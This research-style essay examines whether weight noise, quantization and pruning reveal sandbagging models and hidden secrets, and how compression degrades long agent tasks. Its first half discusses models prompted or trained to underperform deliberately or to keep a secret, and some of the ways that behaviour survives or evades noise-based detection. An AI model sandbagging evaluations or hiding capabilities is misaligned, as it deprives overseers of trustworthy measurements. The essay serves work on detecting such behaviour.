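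Questions about the prompt could separate these possibilities. If a noisy copy can report the incentive and say what a model that cared about it would do, yet still answers every problem correctly, the failure lies somewhere between understanding the situation and acting on it. If the copy can't report the incentive, the noise has affected its use of context, and the experiment doesn't show that noise affects strategy in particular.

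Another useful comparison would be an equally complicated instruction with no strategic content. For example, a researcher could tell the model to work out the right option and then give the letter that follows it in the alphabet. Like deliberate underperformance, this requires the model to find the right answer and then not give it. If the model reverts to giving right answers at the same noise scale in both cases, the noise disrupts the extra step regardless of whether the model takes it for strategic reasons.

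Noise is very unlikely to unlock a password-locked model by reversing the fine-tuning that installed the lock. Noise at σ = 0.001 typically moves the weights only 0.001 along the direction of the fine-tuning, whereas the fine-tuning moved them a distance of 27 in Chen and colleagues' example. The noise would therefore reverse less than 0.01% of the change, and half the time it would push the weights further in the direction of the fine-tuning. If noise opens the lock, it must do so by disturbing the signals that the lock depends on.

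### The conflict with robust instruction following

Badkur and Dak found that instruction following survives more noise than mathematical ability does. This is in tension with the idea that noise stops a model from following an instruction to do badly. If every kind of instruction following outlasted mathematical ability, a model told to do badly should keep following that instruction well after noise had destroyed its ability to solve the problems, and its GSM8K score should hardly rise.

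Some of the conflict may come from how each study summarizes its draws. Badkur and Dak's result describes the average effect of noise, while the improvement ratio uses the most favourable copy. An instruction could survive in most draws but fail in a few, and those few would determine the ratio. The mixture calculation also allows a modest rise in score when skill is more fragile than underperformance. If noise removed about a quarter of the imaginary model's underperformance and nearly half of its skill, its score would rise from 10% to about 19%.

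The instructions are also very different. A model can follow a ban on commas word by word without sacrificing anything. An instruction to do badly on mathematics conflicts with most of what the model learned in training, which rewarded right answers. The model may follow that instruction only by a small margin, and noise tends to overturn the behaviours with the smallest margins. On this account, the two findings are compatible because instructions that conflict with training survive noise less well than those that fit it.

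If margins are the explanation, generalising from sandbagging to all strategic behaviour is risky. Models in these experiments underperform because of a few sentences in a prompt or a little extra training. A strategy that a model had developed over long training and used successfully many times might have margins as large as those of its ordinary skills. Noise would then not tend to remove the strategy first.

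### A replication on a small model

*Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, a project for the AI alignment research training programme ARENA, reproduced the main effect on a test where guessing doesn't help. It used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and the first 350 questions of GSM8K. The author tested ten draws of random noise at five levels, and gave every noisy copy of the model the same questions under two prompts, one asking for careful work and the other for poor performance. Each draw was meant to use the same random numbers at every level and change only their scale, although the author was not completely certain that the code did this correctly.

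Some draws of noise raised the model's score under the sandbagging prompt towards its normal level, but others did not. How much this single-draw selectivity matters depends on what the noise is for. An evaluator trying to expose a hidden ability needs only one successful draw. If 30% of draws work, five draws will include at least one success 83% of the time. Nearly every draw would need to work if noise were used as a safeguard to remove strategic behaviour from a model in use. At the same 30% rate, the strategy would survive in 70% of copies.

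When the small model in the ARENA project underperformed, it usually skipped the reasoning and answered straight away. Among the sandbagging runs, a copy's accuracy closely tracked how often it did this. Under the normal prompt, the model rarely skipped its reasoning at any noise level.

Most of the underperformance depended on how the response began. If the model started with a final answer, it was guessing, but if it started with anything else, it would probably go on to solve the problem. A small shift in the probability of the first few tokens could be enough to switch between the two. The noise may simply have changed how the response began, and the model then worked step by step as usual. There is little sign here of an elaborate strategy that collapsed because it had many parts.

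This also suggests why some draws had no effect. A draw that favoured starting with an answer would preserve or strengthen the underperformance. By symmetry, about half of small random shifts should go in each direction, and only some of those in the helpful direction would be large enough to matter.

With some draws, a little noise lowered the sandbagging model's score, and scaling up the same noise raised it. This could happen because questions differ in how much noise it takes to change the model's response. The noise might first spoil a few answers that were only just right and then, as it grows, push the model into reasoning on many more questions. Part of the initial drop could also be sampling error, which is about 2.7 points for a score of 50% on 350 questions.

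The author also found possible examples of subtler tactics. In a puzzle about a sea monster that surfaces once every hundred years, the model calculated as if it surfaced every year. In another problem, "half the price" could refer to the price per pound or the total price, and the model interpreted it differently than it had under the normal prompt. The author admits that calling this deliberate is speculation. A model this small makes many unintentional mistakes, and a single wrong step looks the same whether or not it is deliberate.

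Small changes to the wording of the prompt strongly affected whether the model sandbagged at all. The same seems to be true of Mistral Large, which is about 80 times bigger. In both cases, noise was acting on behaviour that was already close to disappearing.

### Secrets and harder tasks

If strategic behaviour in general were fragile, noise should also help to uncover other things that a model is hiding, but the results here are less encouraging. *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, a post by Fabien Roger, reports some successes, but Roger found noise "surprisingly ineffective" when he used it to help train a model out of its underperformance. He sampled 640 answers at a time, trained the model on 64 of them and then tested it without noise. Roger, who also co-authored the NeurIPS 2025 version of the study by Tice and colleagues, suspects that better algorithms would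 do much better.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tested activation noise on three kinds of model trained to keep a secret, such as the user's gender. The researchers added noise to the activations of one layer, tried many layers and noise levels, and gave the best setting's responses to an auditor tasked with finding the secret. The noise did not significantly improve the auditor's success rate for any of the three kinds of model. This is only indirect evidence against the hypothesis, because the noise was added to one layer's activations rather than to all the weights.

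The same researchers also had the models choose their words more randomly, without adding noise inside the network, and this did help the auditor slightly. They attribute the gain to less coherent text, which sometimes happened to include words related to gender. As with multiple-choice questions, randomness alone can make a model appear to reveal something, so an experiment with noisy weights should also test an unperturbed model that samples its words more randomly.

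Tice and colleagues and the ARENA project tested only fairly short tasks, which the models could still do after some damage. A reader commenting on *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* points out that on extremely complex tasks, the ability to do the work might collapse long before the deception does. A model could underperform on a hundred-step task by making a single deliberate mistake, but it would have to get every step right to complete the task. Noise that left it able to make the mistake but unable to finish the task would lower its score, and an evaluator would see no sign that it had been holding back.

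## Do quantization and pruning results carry over to random noise?

Most of the evidence on demanding tasks comes from compressed models, because people use those models and want to know what capabilities they have lost. This evidence applies to random noise only if compression does similar damage. Plain rounding is more like noise than pruning is. Its overall effect is fairly close to that of noise, but a rounded model can behave quite differently from a noisy one in particular respects.

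### Rounding error as noise

The simplest quantizers divide each row of a weight matrix into small groups and give each group its own evenly spaced permitted values. With b bits there are 2^b of these values. In the version that Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, used, the step between them is

step = (largest weight − smallest weight) / (2^b − 1)

Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest permitted value, so the error is at most half a step in either direction. If all errors in that range are equally likely, their mean is zero and their variance is step²/12. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this formula assumes many permitted values, so it is less accurate at 3 bits than at 8. Each extra bit roughly halves the step, which cuts the variance to about a quarter.

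Suppose the weights in one group have a standard deviation of 0.02 and run from −0.0525 to 0.0525, about the range one would expect from 128 normally distributed weights.

| Bits | Permitted values | Step | Standard deviation of the error | Relative noise of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.015 | 0.0043 | 22% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.007 | 0.0020 | 10% |
| 8 | 256 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0.6% |

A weight of 0.0137 rounds to 0.0105 at 4 bits and 0.0075 at 3 bits. Gaussian noise matches the 4-bit error at an absolute σ of 0.0020 and the 3-bit error at 0.0043. The noise in Badkur and Dak's experiment, with a relative σ of 0.2, is thus about as large as the 3-bit rounding error.

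These figures are realistic. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, measured the 4-bit error in two 3-billion-parameter models at typically about 9% of the size of the weights.

Quantization error is less like random noise when a group contains an unusually large weight. If one weight in the example were 0.83, the 4-bit step would grow from 0.007 to 0.059, and all the other weights in the group would round to one of three values. Gaussian noise with a fixed σ doesn't depend on the other weights in the group.

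### Noise and rounding at equal size

Khan and T compared rounding with noise in Qwen3-0.6B on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. The original model got 49.6% right and a 4-bit copy got 36.8%. Copies with Gaussian noise matched to the size of the rounding error in each matrix averaged 38.4% over three draws. When they matched the noise to the rounding error group by group instead, accuracy averaged 30.6% over two draws. The overall damage was similar but not identical to that from rounding, and it varied between draws. The five noisy copies gave different answers from an 8-bit copy on 45 to 68% of questions, and the 4-bit copy did so on 51%.

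Rounding also reduced the scores on all four tests by similar proportions. Measured above the 25% expected from guessing, the 4-bit copy kept 46% of the original score on easy school science questions, 51% on harder ones, 46% on MMLU and 54% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues. Sampling error could explain the differences between these figures. The results fit the view that abilities fail together, but every test asked only for a single letter.

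*What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an older comparison, found a larger gap between noise and rounding in some models. It matched artificial noise to the error from 8-bit rounding of both weights and activations. In BLOOM models the noise did about as much harm as the rounding, but in LLaMA models it did considerably more. The results were similar whether the noise was Gaussian, uniform, or fixed in size with a random sign, but they depended heavily on how the noise was spread across large and small values. For the same total amount of noise, making it proportional to each value did the least harm, while concentrating it on small values almost destroyed performance.

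Kaya's experiment is the most informative about selective damage because it measured one behaviour, compliance with jailbreak prompts, under many perturbations of the same size. The original Llama-3.2-3B obeyed these prompts 45.0% of the time. Kaya took the error from 4-bit rounding and added it to the original weights with its sign reversed, at half or twice its size, or shuffled within each group of 64 weights. Kaya also added Gaussian noise of the same size to other copies of the model. The table also gives the rise in loss on the original model's replies to harmless prompts.

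| Change to the weights | Rise in loss | Change in compliance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | 0.038 | −10.3 |
| Half the real error | 0.005 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | 0.224 | −17.8 |
| Real error with its sign reversed | 0.061 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled error, three draws | 0.066 to 0.069 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian noise, three draws | 0.061 to 0.067 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

One would expect this pattern from the first-order and second-order terms in the loss calculation. The change in compliance looks mostly first-order, because it seems to reverse when the error is reversed and less than doubles when the error is doubled. Loss rises whichever sign the error has, and doubling the error raises it more than fourfold. The reversed error's +3.7 could be chance on its own, but the gap between it and the real error's −10.3 is too large to be chance.

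The six random versions changed compliance by an average of −1.1 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The 10.3-point drop is therefore specific to this rounding error rather than Llama-3.2-3B's general response to damage of that size, which makes it an example of single-draw selectivity. However, the three shuffled copies averaged nearly half that drop. Shuffling may preserve something important, but three draws are too few to tell.

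In Qwen2.5-3B, the real quantization error had the opposite effect. When Kaya supplied the first few words of a harmful reply, the 4-bit copy continued it 6.2 points more often than the original, while the random versions did so 0.4 points more often on average.

A preference can be even more sensitive. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to prefer pandas, using number sequences written by a copy of the model that already had that preference. They measured the preference as the increase in the probability of answering "panda" compared with control models. One 4-bit quantization method raised the preference to about 1.3 times its original strength and another cut it to about 0.3 times, although the two methods' errors differed in size by only 4%. Shuffling the first method's errors within their groups produced preferences from 0.2 to 1.6 times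 the original strength.

When Masud and Shefa instead trained the model on text that openly praised pandas, the same set of altered errors left the preference at 0.6 to 1.2 times its original strength. They can't say whether this stability came from the kind of training or from a smaller change to the weights. Either way, two models may express the same preference, or perhaps pursue the same goal, equally strongly and still differ greatly in how well it survives rounding.

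A rounded model is therefore best treated as one random sample. If a 3-bit copy loses more planning ability than recall, the gap may be specific to that copy. Shuffling the rounding errors could easily test this, since it produces any number of new copies with errors of the same size. Without that test, a pattern that recurs across many models and bit widths is much better evidence than a gap in a single copy.

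### Rounding that protects chosen text

Many popular quantizers choose roundings that change each layer's output on some sample text as little as possible, instead of rounding each weight to the nearest value. This process, called calibration, requires running the sample text through the model.

For example, suppose a unit has two inputs that are always equal on the sample text, and the permitted weight values are 0.007 apart. Rounding to the nearest value raises both weights by 0.003, for a total error of 0.006. A calibrated method could raise the first weight by 0.003 and lower the second by 0.004, for a total error of −0.001. This moves the second weight further from its original value but keeps the output closer to the original. The goal is to minimize the average of (e·x)² over the sample text, where x is the input and e is the list of weight errors, rather than the size of e.

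Kaya's measurements show this trade. GPTQ, which adjusts the remaining weights as it rounds each one, produced errors about 11% the size of the weights, compared with 9% for plain rounding. The two sets of errors pointed in rather different directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3. AWQ, which gives extra precision to weights with large inputs, nearly halved the rise in loss for Qwen2.5-3B, from 0.144 to 0.080. But GPTQ did slightly worse than plain rounding on Llama-3.2-3B and failed completely on Qwen2.5-3B.

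The choice of sample text should affect which abilities survive. The method measures error only on that text, so it misses errors that disturb only patterns of signals the text never produces. Kaya's calibrated copies used 128 passages of 512 tokens each, or about 65,000 tokens, which can't cover everything a model does. Calibrating a quantizer on agent sessions should protect the signals an agent uses to keep track of a long job better than calibrating it on encyclopedia articles. A gap between two abilities in a calibrated model may therefore come from the text as much as from the abilities. Random noise doesn't have this bias because it is added without using any sample text.

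### Why pruning is less like noise

The damage from deleting half of a model's weights depends heavily on which half is deleted. If the weights follow a normal distribution around zero, deleting a random half changes a matrix as much as 71% Gaussian noise does, while deleting the half that is smallest in magnitude changes it only as much as 27% noise does.

Like calibrated quantizers, many pruning methods use sample text. WANDA, for example, ranks each weight by its size multiplied by the typical size of its input on that text, then removes the lowest-ranked weights first. An ability that depends on those weights will suffer early, even if it would have withstood random noise. Pruning whole layers does even coarser damage.

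### When an ability rests on a few parts

Random and targeted damage differ most when a function depends on very few parts. Suppose a function works as long as any one of four neurons does. Deleting 1% of all neurons at random would remove all four about once in 100 million tries, while someone who knew which four to delete could disable the function every time.

Language models do contain such bottlenecks. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched for them in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added noise to a model's input 100 times and ranked its neurons by how much their activity changed. They switched off the top-ranked neurons one after another until perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had risen at least tenfold. This took 3 to 45 neurons, depending on the model.

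Llama-3.2-1B had four critical neurons and a normal perplexity of 17.9. Switching off any three of them left perplexity below 25, but switching off all four raised it to 1.6 million. By contrast, in three models of about 70 billion parameters, switching off up to 1,000 neurons at random raised perplexity only gradually.

The damage was not selective. With their critical neurons turned off, the three large models scored zero on seven benchmarks, including mathematics, programming and instruction following. Two of these benchmarks were multiple-choice, where guessing would earn some points, so the models were probably no longer writing readable answers. The zeros are good evidence that the models lost the ability to write, but weaker evidence that they lost their other abilities.

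A single weight can matter as much. Yu and colleagues (2024) reported that deleting one "super weight" could ruin a model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed this in five models by deleting one to six of the weights Yu and colleagues had identified. In Mistral-7B, deleting one weight reduced accuracy on easy science questions from 80.3% to 25.6%, about chance level.

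OLMo-7B was a partial exception. Removing two weights raised its perplexity from 9.6 to about 42,000, but it still got 60.5% of the science questions right, down from 73.3%. The test used likelihood scoring, so here again the model could still choose answers after damage that should have left it almost unable to write them.

Subramanian and colleagues also deleted the two largest weights from each of five other models, with no measurable effect. They conclude that super weights may not exist in every model, but the experiment mainly shows that choosing weights by size is a poor way to find them. Qin and colleagues found 11 critical neurons in one of the five models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, by watching how activity changed.

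Unlike random deletion, Gaussian noise reaches every critical weight on every draw, but it changes large weights only slightly relative to their size. The largest weights in OLMo-1B are around 0.83, and noise with a σ of 0.002 would typically change a weight of that size by about 0.2%, whereas deletion changes it by 100%. An ability that depends on a few large weights could therefore look robust under noise and extremely fragile under ablation. A researcher who found the planning equivalent of a super weight would learn something about how the model plans, but not much about whether noise would stop the model from planning.

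### Edits that remove one ability

Researchers can also search for a change that harms one ability and spares the rest. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) did this by deleting weights. They wrote 2,000 test questions for each of ten abilities, then multiplied each weight by the slope of the loss on those questions to estimate how much deleting it would matter. For each ability, they deleted the 1.024% of feed-forward weights with the highest estimates. Deleting that many at random would amount to about 10% noise, roughly the size of 4-bit rounding.

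The effects were only partly selective. Every benchmark depended on more than one of the ten abilities. Scores on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, fell most after deleting weights associated with factual recall and with understanding relationships in a passage. Deleting the weights associated with quantitative reasoning had only a moderate effect.

Training the edit gives more control. *SCALPEL* (Fu, Duan and Cai, 2026) added a small trained update to each of Llama-3.2-1B's attention and feed-forward matrices. Each update had rank 2, so every change it makes to a layer's output is a mixture of two fixed patterns. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, this means training about 8,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million.

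The training pushed the model to give right and wrong answers equal probability on one kind of task, such as translation or moral reasoning. A penalty limited how much the updates changed the model's signals on ordinary text. According to Fu and colleagues, this removed the target ability while preserving general ability, which they measured on 24 other kinds of task. But the training acted directly on the choice between answers, so it may have blocked the model from using the ability without erasing it.

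Researchers can use the curvature of the loss to find a selective edit without naming an ability in advance. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) estimated this curvature for the feed-forward matrices of OLMo-2 7B, averaged over about 20 million tokens. They split each matrix into components, kept those with the highest average curvature and deleted the rest.

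The deleted components mattered most for memorised text. To see why, suppose 10,000 memorised passages each have a curvature of 1,000 along a direction that no other passage uses. Averaged over all the passages, the curvature along each of these directions is only 0.1. A direction that every passage uses, with a curvature of 5 for each, has an average of 5. So an edit that removes the directions with the lowest average curvature will first remove those used by single memorised passages, even though each passage is very sensitive to its own direction.

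The edit sharply reduced the model's ability to recite its training text. It also harmed factual recall and arithmetic, but logical reasoning and answering questions from a supplied passage largely survived. *How Truncating Weights Improves Reasoning in Language Models* found that some components store general associations that can interfere with reasoning about the prompt, which may explain why removing components sometimes even helps with simple reasoning.

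This order of loss resembles the one Jin and colleagues found under pruning, where models lost the ability to recall facts before the ability to use information in the prompt. The methods may explain this resemblance. Importance-based pruning also removes whatever matters least on typical text, and a weight that serves only a few rare facts will usually rank low. Facts could then disappear first because the method selects them, rather than because they are especially fragile. Gaussian noise, by contrast, disturbs widely shared directions as much as rare ones, so the results of Merullo and colleagues don't imply that noise would harm arithmetic before logic.

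All of these edits depend on information that a random draw lacks, either examples of the target ability or measurements of how the model handles text. Random noise barely moves a model's weights along any one direction chosen in advance, and trying many draws hardly helps. At σ = 0.001, the best of 10,000 draws would move them only about 0.004 in that direction.

These edits show that selective damage is possible, but for noise to weaken planning reliably, a great many directions would have to harm it.

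## Do long agent tasks lose more than accumulating errors predict?

An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, for instance to run a command or edit a file, and reading each result before deciding what to do next. A long task can take well over a hundred calls, so damage that makes each call slightly less reliable can cause long tasks to fail even if the model plans as well as before. To tell whether planning is also damaged, we first need to know how much of the loss these small errors would cause on their own.

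### How small errors multiply

If each step succeeds with probability p, and a task needs all of its n steps to succeed, then

success = pⁿ

Suppose damage lowers p from 99.5% to 99%.

| Steps | Success at 99.5% per step | Success at 99% per step | Share of the original success rate kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 99% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| 50 | 78% | 61% | 78% |
| 150 | 47% | 22% | 47% |

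This damage would look trivial on a 10-step test, but the model now fails more than half of the 150-step tasks it used to complete. Long tasks suffer most even though the chance of failure rose by the same half a percentage point at every step, whether the step involves planning or typing.

Under the same model, an agent can complete a task of ln(s)/ln(p) steps with success rate s, where p is the success rate per step. For a 50% success rate, that is about 138 steps when p is 99.5% and 69 steps when p is 99%, so doubling the failure risk per step roughly halves the task length.

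*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) states the two assumptions behind the pⁿ prediction: each step has the same chance of success whatever happened before, and the agent never corrects a mistake, so one error ruins the task. Both are false for real agents. Agents will complete long tasks less often than pⁿ predicts if steps become more likely to fail as the task goes on, and more often if they recover from errors.

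### How undamaged agents decline

The evaluation organisation METR timed human experts on software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to models. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), the leading models of early 2025 succeeded almost every time on tasks that take a skilled human under about four minutes, and less than 10% of the time on tasks of more than about four hours. Those limits are well out of date, since the length of task that models could complete half the time was doubling about every seven months, but the way success declined with task length is still informative.

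In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. This is the compounding model with minutes in place of steps, and it implies that the agent's success rate has a half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and 80% of tasks lasting about 20 minutes.

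Ord later changed his mind, concluding in 2026 that the risk of failure probably falls as a task goes on, because success declines more slowly at long durations than a constant risk would imply. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success against task length can't establish this. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 0.1% risk of failure per step and the other half 2%. Average success is 52% at 100 steps and 42% at 200, so 48% of attempts fail in the first 100 steps but only 19% of the remainder fail in the next 100. The failure rate drops because most attempts at the harder tasks have already failed, even though the risk within each task is constant.

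Studies that look at individual steps tend to find that the risk of error rises as a task goes on. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) ran nine models on four kinds of synthetic task, for a total of 10,664 runs. Mittal fitted three curves to the decline in success, and the compounding curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But within long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after an error.

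In one of Mittal's tasks, the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links by inspecting one node at a time. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs with eight links. If the risk of failure at each link were constant, it would have succeeded in 0.87², or 76%, of runs with sixteen links, but it succeeded in only 13%. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67% to 27%, while constant risk would have given 45%. These are mostly older models, and the success rates appear to come from only about 15 runs each, but the gap for Qwen2.5-72B is too large to be due to chance.

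Sinha and colleagues tested models on a long task that required no planning. They gave each model a list of words paired with numbers, and at every turn told it which word to look up so it could add that word's number to a running total. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would still have been 86% after 15 turns. So a model can fail at a long task even when it doesn't have to do any planning.

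Part of the decline came from the models' own earlier mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, accuracy at turn 100 fell, and it fell further with more errors, which they call self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show this effect. Self-conditioning can lower the success rate only in tasks that allow recovery, because in other tasks the first error already means failure. Where recovery is possible, damage that causes a few extra errors could lead to more.

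Zhao shows that even the early steps of a task can become harder when the task is longer. Qwen3-8B had to do a chain of small calculations, each using the previous result, and the 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when another 24 followed. Most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens. The drop was larger for gpt-oss-20b, which was tested on chains of 48 and 96 steps. When Zhao restarted Qwen3-8B at step 25 with the correct intermediate value, its failure rate returned to roughly its level on short tasks.

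Longer tasks also change the kinds of failure. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) examined more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5 and Claude agents on web, operating-system, database and robot-control tasks. Planning errors and forgotten constraints made up a larger share of the failures on longer tasks. The shares would stay the same if every step carried the same mixture of risks. But some of the longer tasks also had more nested sub-goals, which makes each planning decision harder. In addition, a language model assigned most of the failure labels, after a check against human judgements on 40 runs.

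So even an undamaged agent often loses more on long tasks than its short-task reliability implies. We would therefore learn little about the damage if a damaged agent did worse than pⁿ, with p measured on short tasks. It is fairer to compare the damaged agent with the original model on the same long tasks.

### One model at two to four bits per weight

*NariQ* (Kim, 2026) makes this comparison for the open model Qwen3.8-27B. The long tasks come from DeepSWE, a benchmark that Epoch AI describes as 113 original programming tasks drawn from 91 open-source projects, with a program checking how the finished code behaves. An average task takes an agent about 150 tool calls and 50 minutes.

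One 3-bit version, made with GSQ-RCO, scores 96.9% on the AIME mathematics competition, against the original's 97.7%, but solves only 63% as many DeepSWE tasks as the original. This is the most striking gap between short and long tasks among the compression results.

Compounding can explain it with a very small change per call. If damage multiplies the chance of getting through each of 150 calls by 1 − d, then

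(1 − d)¹⁵⁰ = 0.63

which gives d = 0.003, or an added failure risk of 0.3% per call. The original solved about 40% of the tasks, which corresponds to a risk of about 0.6% per call. The compressed version's risk would be about 0.9%. A short test of tool use could easily miss a difference that small.

The contrast with AIME also shrinks if one thinks of the damage as multiplying the existing risk. Success over n steps with a small risk q per step is about e^(−nq). If damage multiplies q by a factor f at every step, then

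new success = (old success)^f

The number of steps cancels out, so the loss depends only on f and on how often the original model succeeded. On DeepSWE, the drop from 40% to 26% requires f = 1.5. The same factor would lower AIME from 97.7% to 96.6%, close to the compressed model's 96.9%. A 50% rise in risk would therefore explain both results, and AIME barely moved because the original model hardly ever failed there.

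The difficulty confound applies here too. The two benchmarks differ in both task length and how often the original model succeeds, and the difference in success rate alone could produce the gap. A better comparison would use short programming problems that the original model solves 40% of the time, or long tasks that it almost always completes.

Kim's own method, NariQ, removed the gap at 3.0 and 2.5 bits. It calibrates the quantizer on the original model's agent sessions and counts errors only on the tokens the model wrote, ignoring the long files and tool outputs in between. The 3.0-bit and 2.5-bit versions solved 47 and 46 tasks, compared with 44 for the original, but the 2.0-bit version solved only 33.

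The table compares these versions with others of the same model. The third column gives the KL divergence on agent sessions, which measures how far the compressed model's next-token probabilities differ from the original's (zero means no difference). The last column gives the added risk per call that would explain the DeepSWE result over 150 calls. EXL3 is another compression method, and Unsloth is a company that publishes compressed models.

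| Version | Bits per weight | KL divergence on agent sessions | DeepSWE tasks solved, relative to the original | Added risk per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NariQ | 3.00 | 0.006 | 107% | none |
| NariQ | 2.50 | 0.012 | 105% | none |
| Unsloth | 2.85 | 0.028 | 72% | 0.22% |
| GSQ-RCO | 3.00 | 0.028 | 63% | 0.31% |
| NariQ | 2.00 | 0.028 | 75% | 0.19% |
| GSQ-RCO | 2.75 | 0.044 | 61% | 0.33% |
| Unsloth | 2.50 | 0.045 | 54% | 0.41% |
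| EXL3 | 2.91 | 0.048 | 24% | 0.95% |
| Unsloth | 2.27 | 0.059 | 32% | 0.76% |
| GSQ-RCO | 2.50 | 0.062 | 42% | 0.58% |

The KL divergence predicts the loss fairly well, but the number of bits predicts it poorly. Three versions with 2.00, 2.85 and 3.00 bits have almost the same divergence and keep similar shares of the original's success. The added risk per call also grows very roughly in line with the divergence, except in the EXL3 version, which does much worse than its neighbours. We would expect this pattern if many small errors were adding up, but it isn't proof, because the divergence measures differences in probabilities rather than failed steps.

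NariQ at 2.0 bits is also evidence against the idea that long tasks always lose the most. It kept 75% of the original's success on DeepSWE, compared with 63% for the 3-bit GSQ-RCO version, but its AIME score fell to 86.0%, far below GSQ-RCO's 96.9%. NariQ's risk rose by a factor f of about 1.3 on DeepSWE and more than 6 on AIME. Each version beats the other on one test, as in a double dissociation, but the DeepSWE difference could be due to chance.

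The text Kim used for tuning seems to be part of the reason. An earlier 2.0-bit version, tuned only on coding sessions, scored 77.3% on AIME, and adding general text, including mathematics and science, raised this to 86.0%. The tuning text doesn't fully explain the DeepSWE results, though, because NariQ also encodes the weights more efficiently and gives more bits to the parts of the network that need them. At 3.0 bits, the more efficient encoding alone cut the divergence on agent sessions 3.2-fold, and the later changes together cut it a further 2.7-fold.

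The results also call for caution because they all concern one model. Kim ran the original and the NariQ versions with the agent program Claude Code, making one attempt per task, but took the results for the other versions from Unsloth, which used a different program and at least three attempts per task. Dividing each result by the original's score in the same set-up reduces the effect of these differences but doesn't remove it. With one attempt per task, a count of 44 out of 113 has a standard error of about 5 tasks, so NariQ at 3.0 and 2.5 bits could have lost a tenth of the original's success undetected.

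The measured loss also depends on how strictly the benchmark counts success. At 2.0 bits, the average share of a task's new tests that passed fell from 83.0% to 75.7%, which is 91% of the original score. In the same runs, the number of fully solved tasks fell to 75% of the original, because a task counts as solved only if every test passes.

Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, provides another test of the compounding model. The 3-bit GSQ-RCO version kept 87% of the original's score on it. If each call carried the same added risk as on DeepSWE, the tasks would take about 45 calls on average. The same calculation for the other versions in Unsloth's results with at most 3 bits gives 33 to 100 calls. The true average is the same for all of them, so either the estimates are very noisy or the added risk per call differs between the two benchmarks. Counting the calls would help show which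 explanation is right.

Even heavier compression can leave an agent unable to write valid tool calls, which makes it fail at tasks of any length. Unsloth warns that its 1-bit versions of Qwen3.8-27B keep their general knowledge but often loop, fail to call tools or never stop calling them. This looks like the earlier finding that damaged models can choose an answer they can no longer write. Not every 1-bit model fails this way, since Unsloth reports that a 1-bit version of another model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, scores 54.0% on DeepSWE.

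### When an agent can recover from its mistakes

Agents can often try again after a failed call. To see how this affects the compounding model, suppose an agent makes 20 calls and damage doubles the risk of error from 5% to 10% per call. The table shows the chance that the agent makes no more than a given number of errors.

| Errors allowed | Success at 5% risk | Success at 10% risk | Share kept |
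|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 12% | 34% |
| 2 | 92% | 68% | 73% |
| 10 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The same damage to the steps is catastrophic, moderate or invisible in the task score, depending on how well the task tolerates errors. The steps may therefore be damaged even if the score on an error-tolerant task doesn't change.

Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, found this in a real agent. They tested 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions of several models on τ²-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer. In the telecom tasks, the agent has tools for looking up accounts, and the customer has tools for checking and changing phone settings. The agent can ask the customer to use the customer's tools but can't call them itself. An episode ends in failure after ten failed calls.

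Rounding Gemma-4-31B to 4 bits raised the share of its tool calls that went to unavailable tools from 19.5% to 38.3%, but its success rate fell only from 66.7% to 65.4%. If errors compounded strictly, so that one such call failed the whole episode, success rates would be far lower. The original made about 7.3 calls per episode, and the chance of making that many without this error is about 21%. For the 4-bit version, with 9.4 calls, it is about 1%.

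Jang and colleagues then rescored the logged episodes, counting one as a success only if it had stayed within a smaller error limit. The gap between the two versions grew from 1.3 points with ten errors allowed to 7.5 with five and 16.7 with two. The extra errors were already in the original runs, but the generous limit had hidden them. These figures are projections from existing runs, and agents working under a real two-error limit might behave differently.

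The 4-bit agent was no worse than the original at recovering from failed calls. In both versions, 55% of the episodes with at least one failed call ended in success. But the 4-bit agent averaged 3.64 failed calls per episode, compared with 1.45 for the original. It used up all ten allowed errors in 46 of 456 episodes, compared with 5 for the original. The score fell only slightly, which suggests that many of those 46 episodes would have failed anyway.

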